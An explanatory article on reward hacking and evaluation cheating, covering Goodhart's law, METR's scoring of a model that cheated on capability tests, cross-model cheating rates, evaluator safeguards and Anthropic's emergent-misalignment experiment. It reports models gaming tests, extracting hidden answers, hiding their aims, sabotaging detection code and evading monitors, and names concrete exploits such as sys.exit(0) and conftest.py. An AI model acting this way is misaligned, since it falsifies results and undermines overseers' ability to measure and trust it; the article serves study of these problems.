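# Gaming of proxy metrics by AI systems and by the evaluators paid to test them

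## What a proxy metric is and who can game it

A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal nobody can measure directly. Exam marks stand in for learning, and waiting times for the quality of a hospital. Developers, the companies that train AI models, rely on proxies more than most, because machine learning strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, so everything they want to train needs a score. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists some common proxies, which are user ratings for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing tests for working code. Gaming a proxy means raising it in ways that do not serve the goal behind it. Both AI models and the organisations that test them can do this.

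The main reason to use proxies anyway is that they save time. An experienced reader may need an hour to judge whether code does what its users need, leaves the rest of the program intact and makes sense to the next programmer. A unit test, a short program that runs the code on a chosen input and checks the output, takes a fraction of a second and can run again after every attempt. User ratings are also quick to collect, since a thumbs-up arrives at once, while it may take weeks to learn whether an answer helped someone.

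Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) add in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that qualities such as truthfulness and safety have no simple algorithmic definition. Developers therefore reduce them to a single score, which loses information, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can get the same score.

### Goodhart's law

The best-known warning about proxies comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks trying to control inflation began to set targets for the money supply. Each tended to pick the monetary aggregate (one of several ways of counting money) that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns looked worst for the aggregates the banks had chosen. That July, the British economist Charles Goodhart said at a conference in Sydney that a pattern in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure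 is placed upon it for control purposes". A Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography identifies his conference paper, on monetary management in the UK, as the first reference to Goodhart's law.

Goodhart's retrospective, *Goodhart's law* (2018), describes the remark as a humorous throwaway based on limited observation. People now mostly quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 version, in which making a measure a target is enough to spoil it. Both wordings are stronger than the evidence Goodhart had, and neither specifies how much pressure a measure can bear before it fails.

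In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, whose training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The clicks were useful information, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but rewarding the model for them sometimes favoured agreeable answers. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive acts, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the fault to several changes in combination, so the clicks were probably only part of the cause. Before the release, automated evaluations had looked good and users in a small trial had liked the model, but some expert testers had thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released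 the update. The trial relied on much the same kind of approval as the new reward, so it was poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to please users.

### Specification gaming and reward hacking

Specification gaming means meeting the letter of a stated task while missing its purpose. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a simulated robot arm meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which put the bottom face on top, and collected the reward without stacking anything.

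Strictly, reward hacking is when an AI system exploits the reward signal or the grader that scores it, but authors do not keep to this definition. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats the two terms as synonyms. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, point out that some writers reserve "reward hacking" for exploits during training, while others apply it to any exploitation of an evaluation, even after training has ended. Rogero uses the term more broadly still, applying it to an image classifier that had no reward signal. The classifier learned from labelled examples and detected pneumonia partly by recognising scans from hospitals with many pneumonia patients.

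A more practical distinction, which *AI Finds A Way* also draws, is between a flawed reward and a flawed environment. With the Lego block, the reward was wrong, and the fix is to reward something else. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, a simulated robot that should have learned to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, and the designers had to fix the simulator. The distinction is fuzzy because the reward and the environment together define the task.

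None of this requires intent, as OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) makes clear. ChatGPT offered its users a choice of personalities, among them "Nerdy", and OpenAI trained its models for that personality with a reward meant to encourage a playful style. The reward turned out to favour creatures. When OpenAI compared answers to the same problem with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin", the answers with creatures tended to score higher in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. (OpenAI speaks of a reward signal. Rogero, retelling the story, speaks of a reward model, which is a model trained to predict human judgements and then used to score another model's outputs.)

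The habit grew over several model generations. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. By the time of GPT-5.4, the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy setting, yet during training mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that setting. Some of the models' outputs, including ones that mentioned goblins, then went into the training data for later models, which strengthened the habit. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5's training had already begun.

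One goblin in an answer may well be playful, so the first few answers hardly count as failures. The problem was that the goblins kept appearing and spread. Training made a high-scoring habit more frequent, which can explain the story without a model that planned to fool anyone. Other cases do look deliberate. Rogero cites a benchmark by the researcher Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes came with an explicit rationale in the model's written reasoning. Whoever relies on the score is equally misinformed either way, which is a good reason to leave intent out of the definition.

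### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. They compare policies, a policy being a rule that fixes what a system does in each situation. A proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. In symbols, with J for the average total reward that a policy earns, there are two policies π and π′ such that

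J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy counts only the attic. A robot that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy, though its work is worth 2 to the owner. If it cleans only the attic instead, its proxy score rises to 1, but the value to the owner falls to 1 because one fewer room is clean.

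A proxy that leaves something out can still be safe. Suppose it rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen. Any switch that raises this proxy adds at least one rewarded room and loses at most one unrewarded one, so the true reward never falls. This no longer holds if the robot can act randomly. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic averages 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 on both, so switching to that policy raises the proxy but lowers the true reward.

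Skalse and colleagues prove that when every policy is available, including those that act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally. Non-trivial unhackable proxies always exist when the set of policies is finite, so Skalse and colleagues recommend limiting either the available policies or the amount of optimisation.

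Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict, and say that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. Some of the pairs that make a proxy hackable involve behaviour that training would never reach. A robot learning to wash dishes, they note, is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) takes the objection further, arguing that a useful definition should apply only to proxies that somebody might reasonably choose, and should specify how far the true reward must fall before the result counts as hacking. It starts from proxies that correlate with the true reward, which seems closer to how people use the term. The 2022 theorem still supports a default expectation that almost any proxy can be raised by some behaviour that lowers the true reward, but whether training or self-interest will lead anyone to that behaviour remains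 an open question in each case.

### The chain of delegation

So far the party being measured has been a model, but models are at the bottom of a chain with a proxy at every link. The public, or a regulator acting for it, cannot examine an AI model directly, so it relies on an evaluator, an organisation outside the developer that tests the developer's models or reviews its safety claims. The evaluator gives the model tasks to carry out.

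| Link | What people want | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Public or regulator relies on evaluator | A true account of what the model can do and how dangerous it is | Reports delivered, contracts renewed, access granted, agreement with the client |
| Evaluator tests the developer's model | Knowledge of how the model will behave in real use | Scores on a limited set of test tasks |
| Model acts on a task | The task done as the person meant it | Tests passed, ratings received, points from a grader |

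At the bottom of the chain, a model can game a metric in mundane ways. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built a test in which a model handles customer service and has to send each customer a link for rating the conversation. The model can raise its average rating by not sending the link to angry customers. The ratings it receives are still genuine, but their average is no longer a reliable measure of customer satisfaction. The developer, in the middle of the chain, can also game metrics by preparing a model for the particular tests it expects.

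The top link differs in who controls the rewards. The public wants accuracy but can seldom check it, while the developer whose model is being tested often controls contracts and access to models. Agreement with the client is an especially awkward proxy for accuracy. A developer that knows its model well should agree with an accurate report, so agreement carries some information, but a lenient report is an easier way to get it. As with the goblins, no one has to intend the result. If developers renew contracts with the evaluators whose findings they like, lenient evaluators will grow and strict ones will shrink, even if the staff of both are honest. Institutions can also game a measure knowingly. Skalse and colleagues mention universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective.

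### Three ways for a measure to fail

A proxy metric can be a poor measure even when no one games it. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and an automated grader decides whether a model's fix passes. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluator METR asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 AI-written fixes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The maintainers also reviewed human fixes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them, so METR adjusted the results for their strictness. After that adjustment, they would still have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the grader. Some of the rejected fixes were badly written, some broke other code and some did not solve the problem. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and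 had one attempt without the feedback a human contributor would normally get. METR was not looking for gaming, and the gap can be explained without it, because the tests check only some of what maintainers care about.

Optimisation can also spoil a measure that was good enough to begin with. Early in training, a higher score usually does mean better work. Wang and colleagues describe how strong optimisation then pushes a model towards outputs unlike those on which the measure was built, where a higher score no longer reliably means better work. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the true reward rose with the proxy, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found similar evidence in language models. They compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, which makes a model more likely to repeat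 behaviour that scored well. In all four pairs, the trained model gamed the same set of tasks more often, by 32% to 170%. Part of that rise may be due to greater competence, because some of the models could not get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat before this training.

The evaluator can also game a metric. Goodhart's retrospective notes that authorities who have set a target often want to show that they have met it, and may ignore the regulated party's manipulation of the figures when they see it, so that they can claim success. Even when a test is sound and the model does not game it, an evaluator who gains from a particular answer can still report a false result. Better or secret test items do not prevent this, because the evaluator distorts the true result after obtaining it. Remedies have to address who pays the evaluator, who chooses it, and whether anyone repeats its work.

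## A model that cheated on its capability test: METR and GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, METR tested how long a software task the new model could complete. Sol cheated so often that the same runs gave an estimate of 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. Length is the time a skilled person needs, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task much faster. METR describes its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the work, and uses the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed as the task's length. The model gets six attempts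 at each task, and a program scores them.

From these results METR fits a curve for the chance of success:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula uses the logarithm of time, so going from one hour to two has the same effect as going from eight to sixteen. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. The fitted h and β are the values that make the observed successes and failures most likely. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average β of roughly 0.6 on the original tasks. With that slope, a model succeeds about 35% of the time on tasks twice as long as its horizon and 23% on tasks four times as long.

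These percentages average over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. A horizon estimate therefore depends on which tasks are in the set, especially which long ones, because there are few of them.

That shortage became serious as models improved. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. For Sol, METR used the set of 228 tasks described in its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

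METR's estimates were already imprecise for models whose cheating caused no such trouble. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the specific number literally.

### Three estimates from the same runs

METR counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task disallows. Sol did both kinds of thing. On one task it used its intermediate submissions to uncover hidden tests, and on another it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. (OpenAI had to approve METR's published summary under a confidentiality agreement.)

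METR's standard rule is to mark a cheating attempt as a failure. For Sol, METR also calculated the results under two other rules.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Too low |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None published | Too high |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Probably too high |

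A made-up case shows how the estimates can spread so far. Suppose a model attempts a 16-hour task six times, succeeding honestly twice, failing honestly once and cheating three times. Its success rate is 33% if the cheats count as failures, 83% if they count as successes and 67% if they are left out. If this were the only task and β were 0.6, the horizon would be about 7, 103 or 36 hours, respectively. METR's real fit uses the whole task set, which dilutes the effect of any one task, but the set has so few long tasks that each one still affects the estimate a good deal.

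Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can underestimate the model's ability, because Sol might have completed some of the tasks honestly if it had not taken the shortcut. The rule is reasonable for a customer who wants to know how much honest work the model will deliver. But METR wanted to know what the model could do, including whether it could automate AI research, and for that purpose an underestimate is more dangerous than an overestimate.

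Counting cheats as successes credits Sol with tasks it did not solve. It also removes many of the long-task failures needed to locate the point where success drops off. Without those failures, the fitted curve extends far past the tasks that METR can measure reliably. A horizon of 270 hours would be nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

Excluding the attempts in which Sol cheated probably removes more would-be failures than would-be successes, because other experiments suggest that models cheat more when the honest route is hard. It also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

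If METR had caught every cheat, the right estimate would lie roughly between 11.3 and 270 hours, a 24-fold range, because each of those attempts would otherwise have either succeeded or failed. By comparison, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's published intervals, including the one of 5 to 40 hours, reflect chance variation in tasks and runs but not the choice of scoring rule, which is the largest source of doubt.

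METR may also have missed some cheating, which would then count as honest success under every rule. It flags suspicious runs by machine and by hand, and several people review them, but its earlier methods each missed some cases. In 2025 it checked the same runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an AI monitor, which it called crude, and with a search for unusually high scores. Both methods found the same two cases, the monitor found two more that the search had missed, and the search found one that the monitor had missed.

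METR concluded that none of the three estimates for Sol was a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities to judge that Sol was not significantly more capable than the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. That judgement is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than a robust measurement by METR would have been, because OpenAI supplied the scores and Sol could be an exception to the trend.

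### Telling a model not to cheat

An obvious remedy is to forbid cheating in the instructions. METR had tried this a year earlier with o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, and published the results in June 2025 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. The model's task was to speed up a program for training language models. METR added one of four texts to the instructions, ran the model 20 times with each, and counted how often its first response described a plan to cheat.

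Rogero reproduces the results, in which o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original instructions. The rate stayed at 80% when METR asked it not to cheat, and fell to 70% when METR asked it not to "reward hack". When METR asked it to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended, the rate rose to 95%. In the longest request, METR told o3 that researchers would use its program in work on Alzheimer's disease and asked it not to take shortcuts, but it still planned to cheat in 70% of runs.

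With 20 runs per version, a single run changes the result by five percentage points, so the differences could easily be chance. The experiment cannot rule out a small benefit from such requests, but they clearly did not solve the problem on this task. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the cheating either. METR showed o3 a cheating plan that the model had produced on another task and asked ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention. o3 answered "no" every time, though on some other tasks it reliably defended what it had done.

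METR paid its human testers more for better scores, so they also had a reason to cheat, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in the same way as the models. This comparison somewhat understates human cheating, because people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few did that.

More specific instructions seem to work better. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues named the exact exploit they wanted models to avoid, for example by telling a customer-service model not to choose who received the rating link according to how the conversation had gone. This lowered the rate of cheating for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Cheating almost vanished in a test where a model short of its sales quota could log invalid sales, but fell much less in coding tests. An evaluator can write such an instruction only for an exploit it already knows about.

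Giving models an honest alternative also helps. In another test by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, one of the files a model had to work from was empty, and a loose automatic check accepted any answer in the right format. When the researchers told models to skip tasks they could not solve, the rate of invented answers fell below 3% for every model except xAI's Grok 4, for which it fell to 7%.

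### Cheating rates across models

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on tasks such as searching server logs and building data pipelines. Each task had an honest solution, but the environment also allowed shortcuts, such as reading a file of precomputed answers or inventing results that would pass a superficial check. Thaman scored correctness and cheating separately, so a run could be both correct and dishonest. The share of runs in which a model took a shortcut ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

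DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero, cheated in only 0.6% of runs. In later training, R1-Zero learned through reinforcement learning, while V3 learned mainly from examples. Because the models differed in more than one way, Thaman treats this as strong evidence about the whole training process.

Thaman then made the tasks harder, with more data, tighter limits and extra checks, while leaving the available shortcuts unchanged. The rate rose for all 13 models, including from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet's increase alone could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a rise in every model. This pattern is the main reason to think that leaving out Sol's cheating attempts biased the estimate upwards.

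Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested models in a wider range of settings, five of the eight unrelated to coding. Every leading model they tested exploited most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. Reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploitation by an average of 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Models also cheated more when given a larger reasoning budget, but for three of the six models the difference was within the margin of error.

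A later Claude model looked much less trustworthy on another test than Claude models do in these two comparisons. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Rogero, the report found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of a test called MirrorCode, often through elaborate efforts to steal the grading criteria.

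The results for o3 vary just as much. METR detected cheating by an early version in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large collection of software tasks, but in every run of one task from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. METR says this may be because the RE-Bench tasks let the model see the entire scoring function. They may also be harder. A low cheating rate on one set of tasks is therefore poor evidence of how the same model will behave on others.

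### Do more capable models cheat more?

Sol was a new and capable model with a record cheating rate, but studies disagree on whether cheating grows with capability. CAISI, the AI centre at the US standards institute NIST, cites an experiment with impossible versions of common benchmarks, which a model could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more. Rogero adds that Claude models were an exception, and that the software company Cursor found a similar rise with capability in every model family except OpenAI's GPT. On SpecBench, a benchmark of long coding tasks, more capable models cheated less.

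The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no clear trend either way. For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, AISI had five models hack a simulated computer system, within set limits, to find a secret string. An AI monitor looked for attempts to go outside those limits, and all five models made some. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as 14.1% of runs, and ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026) gives 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. AISI suspects that training methods matter a great deal, and capability alone does not determine the rate.

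Thaman's results fit that explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated on the standard versions of the tasks, while o3 cheated in 11.8% of runs. Capability cannot account for that gap, because the two models completed almost the same share of tasks, 88.5% for Opus and 87.9% for o3.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the tasks. If a task has no honest solution, greater skill can only help a model cheat, but if it has one, a better model has less need of a shortcut. To find the limit of a new model's ability, evaluators have to give it tasks it can barely do, and cheating is most tempting on those tasks. Sol's high rate of cheating may partly reflect that METR was testing it near the limit of its ability, though other models cheated less on the same tasks.

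Results also depend on whether a study counts attempts or successes. CAISI searched its own records for cheating on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges with secret strings to find. All the models sometimes tried to guess the string, and none succeeded that way. Only o3 and GPT-5, two of the newer and more capable models, passed by finding solutions on the internet, o3 once and GPT-5 three times. Four cases are very few, but they suggest that a model's skill may affect whether cheating works more than whether the model tries it. Taken together, these studies do not support the broad claim that more capable models cheat more often.

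### Closing the loopholes

CAISI published its advice to evaluators in late 2025, after reviewing its own test records. CAISI defines cheating by what the evaluator intended, regardless of whether the model broke an explicit rule or understood that it was doing anything wrong. Loopholes make comparisons unfair because they disadvantage models that follow the spirit of the instructions.

The first recommendation in CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* is to review the full record of what a model did. Spot checks easily miss rare cheating, so CAISI uses several AI reviewers and has people check what they flag. The reviewers became more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solution and examples of what does and does not count as cheating. AISI found that asking the model whether it cheated is a poor substitute, because models did not consistently admit to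 cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. They also often left no trace of it in their written reasoning.

CAISI also tells evaluators to remove loopholes before the test. They can delete leaked answers, keep the model from editing the files that score it, and add checks the model cannot see. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline and limits its hacking tests to approved websites and software downloads. Such barriers can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests. METR examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

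The instructions should state every rule the evaluator means to enforce and no others. CAISI once barred models from looking up any further information about a software flaw, although human researchers would normally download the program's source code. It now allows the source code and forbids only outside analyses of the flaw and ready-made attacks. CAISI wants benchmark developers to publish such rules so that different evaluators run the same test. For example, CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without.

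For rule-breaking that still happens, CAISI suggests discarding the affected runs if they are rare and automatically marking them as failures if they are common. METR got 71 hours for Sol with the first rule and 11.3 hours with the second, but neither rule can recover what the model would have done honestly. An evaluator that closes the loophole and repeats the test at least gets a new observation.

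Thaman found that closing loopholes through stricter checks, less access to files and some randomised intermediate results cut the average cheating rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Thaman expects diminishing returns as models find subtler exploits. An evaluator working to a release date may also lack the time to find each loophole, fix it and rerun the long tasks.

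Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in November that the capabilities that matter for AI research and development were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). METR had said in January that it was working on adding more long tasks. These would ease the shortage that made Sol's estimates so unstable, but they would not settle how to score attempts in which a model cheats.

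A December report, covered in Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, found that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. METR had written in June that it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. It found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. OpenAI had already told METR of incidents in which a model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to tell whether a model has stopped cheating or only become better at hiding it, and ordinary pre-release tests do not provide that access.

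## What happens when training rewards a loophole: Anthropic's coding experiment

Evaluators such as METR see a model's cheating after training has produced it. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic examined the training stage itself in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. They let a model learn to cheat on coding tasks, then observed it in other situations. The model had also begun to hide its aims, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage AI safety research, although the training had rewarded none of this.

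### How training strengthens an exploit

In reinforcement learning on code, a model usually attempts the same task several times, and a program scores each attempt by running tests. Training then makes attempts that scored above average more likely and the others less likely. Because the score depends only on the test results, training reinforces a trick that passes the tests just as it would reinforce a good solution, even if only one attempt in a thousand uses the trick.

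Some algebra shows how this can go unnoticed for a while and then speed up. Suppose the model uses an exploit with probability p, the exploit always passes, and an honest attempt passes with probability q. The average score is J = p + (1 − p)q. Let θ be the log-odds of using the exploit, log(p / (1 − p)), which is roughly what training adjusts. The push towards the exploit is then

dJ/dθ = p(1 − p)(1 − q).

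There is no push at p = 0, because a model that never tries the exploit is never rewarded for it. With q at 20%, the push is 250 times stronger when half the attempts use the exploit than when one in a thousand does. It weakens again as p approaches 1, because few honest attempts remain for comparison. The factor 1 − q makes the push strongest on tasks the model can rarely solve honestly.

A model may also learn to cheat before reinforcement learning begins. For *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and Khan (2026) built a test environment that records both whether a program passes its tests and whether its mathematics is correct. They first trained open models to imitate worked examples, a common way to pass on a stronger model's skills. The models learned to cheat even when as little as 1% of the examples contained cheating. Reinforcement learning then amplified the cheating and spread it to other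 kinds of tasks.

### What Anthropic did

MacDiarmid and colleagues started with a pretrained model, which had learned to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. They told it about exploits either by training it further on synthetic documents, written to resemble ordinary text, or by putting hints in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a task. They then ran reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's own production training, choosing ones they knew could be exploited.

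The exploits were simple. The model could call `sys.exit(0)`, which ends the program before any test runs and reports success. It could return an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeds. Or it could write a `conftest.py` file, which the testing software loads automatically, to turn failures into passes.

The model learned to cheat, and when its cheating began to increase rapidly, its scores rose sharply on tests of misalignment (behaviour that goes against what its developers want). When the researchers asked the model about its goals, in about half of its answers it reasoned about how to hide its real aims behind a harmless reply. They also asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, and it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts.

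Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main effect with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and a much simpler environment of 103 coding problems. They deliberately made the tests wrong, so an honest solution would normally fail (q is close to zero), and gave the model hints about exploits. The models that learned to cheat eventually did so in nearly every attempt.

Jose and Stastny looked for wider effects by putting the models through conversations with an automated auditor and two staged dilemmas. In one dilemma, the model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system that detects misaligned AI. In the other, it could frame a human colleague for a legal violation so that the company would expand its AI trading programme. Misbehaviour rose as the models learned to cheat. It did not rise in training runs where the model never learned to cheat,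 and it was lower when the researchers patched the loopholes. This suggests that the rewarded cheating caused the increase, since reinforcement learning on much the same problems did not cause it by itself.

### Was the cheating arranged?

The experiment cannot show how often ordinary training produces a cheat, because the researchers taught a model to cheat and then put it in an environment that rewarded cheating. In the algebra above, the documents and hints raise p past the stage at which an exploit is too rare to grow.

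The Anthropic team replies that they supplied only the knowledge of the exploits. The environments were real, and nobody trained or instructed the model to deceive or sabotage. This answers part of the objection, because the surprising finding is the spread from cheating to other behaviour, which the researchers did not introduce.

Later evidence also suggests that models need no help to find exploits. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team trained a coding model to fix real bugs from GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. A project's history could contain the official fix, so the team removed the parts that would give the answer away, along with the links back to GitHub. Late in training, the model began to restore the links or download the project again to get the fix. The team had not planted these exploits and believed that nobody had reported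 such behaviour before.

It is less clear whether wider misbehaviour also arises without synthetic documents or hints. When researchers trained two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on varied exploitable coding tasks without either, both cheated often, but training hardly changed their scores on Anthropic's tests of misalignment. In a further experiment by Jose and Stastny, synthetic documents about cheating made a model more willing to disrupt the monitoring system before reinforcement learning had started. Their main result used only hints in the prompt, so documents cannot be the whole explanation. The evidence supports a real effect, but nobody has yet established the conditions that produce it, and developers should not assume that every model that learns to cheat will also misbehave in other ways.

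### Three ways to limit the damage

MacDiarmid and colleagues found that preventing the cheating also prevented the wider misbehaviour. This is the most direct remedy, but the developer has to know about the loophole.

The researchers also tried ordinary safety training on a model that had already learned to cheat. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kind of answers people prefer, with chat-style prompts. According to the summary in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), misbehaviour fell to zero on tests that resembled chat, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted with tools. A developer who tested only conversations would have concluded that the training had worked. Safety training on a wider range of situations worked better.

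The third remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the developer adds a line to the training prompt saying that exploiting the tests is acceptable, then leaves it out once the model is in use. The model still learns to cheat, but in Anthropic's experiment the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%, and the company has begun to use the method in training Claude. In a replication by Jose and Stastny, models that learned to cheat with this prompt scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. But Jose and Stastny note that an earlier replication by AISI researchers found no measurable benefit.

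### Why permission might help

MacDiarmid and colleagues propose an explanation based on the text models first learn from, where cheating tends to go with other bad conduct. When training rewards a model for cheating without permission, the model may become more like the sort of character who would do that, and who would also lie and sabotage. If the prompt permits the exploit, an obedient assistant could take the same action, so rewarding it is less likely to change the model's other behavior.

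*Inoculation Prompting* (2025), one of two papers that introduced the method, offers a related account in which the prompt already makes the model more likely to show the unwanted trait, so training has less to change. Only prompts whose meaning fitted the trait worked. These experiments trained models to imitate examples rather than using reinforcement learning, so they support the explanation only indirectly.

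Jose and Stastny tested whether a developer could give the permission in advance, without changing the later training. They trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and patch weaknesses. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models not trained on the documents.

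Documents did work when they created a new association. After Jose and Stastny trained a model on documents linking reward hacking with a preference for judging actions by their consequences, learning to cheat made the model reason that way more. They suggest that their documents were too few to override the older link between cheating and bad character. A much larger set might override it, but a model's stated opinion of cheating evidently doesn't reliably predict how learning to cheat will change the model.

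### What can bring the misbehaviour back

*Inoculation Prompting* already mentioned that inoculation may also teach the model to misbehave only when it sees something like the training prompt. Ordinary tests leave that prompt out, so they would miss the problem.

Dubiński and colleagues looked for such triggers in several sets of models. In one set, they trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched facts about Hitler's life, such as a favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. The 90 questions all asked for an unusual answer format. Without inoculation, the trained model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of its answers to questions that asked for that format. The researchers then inoculated ten copies by adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. This suppressed the persona in nine of them as long as the system prompt was empty.

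When the researchers put the instruction back, those models claimed to be Hitler nearly every time, far more often than without inoculation. Instructions with different meanings also worked as triggers, including "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The rates varied greatly between copies, ranging from 0% to 90% for the funny-roleplay instruction. A developer could hardly predict every trigger, since even an instruction with the opposite meaning can be one.

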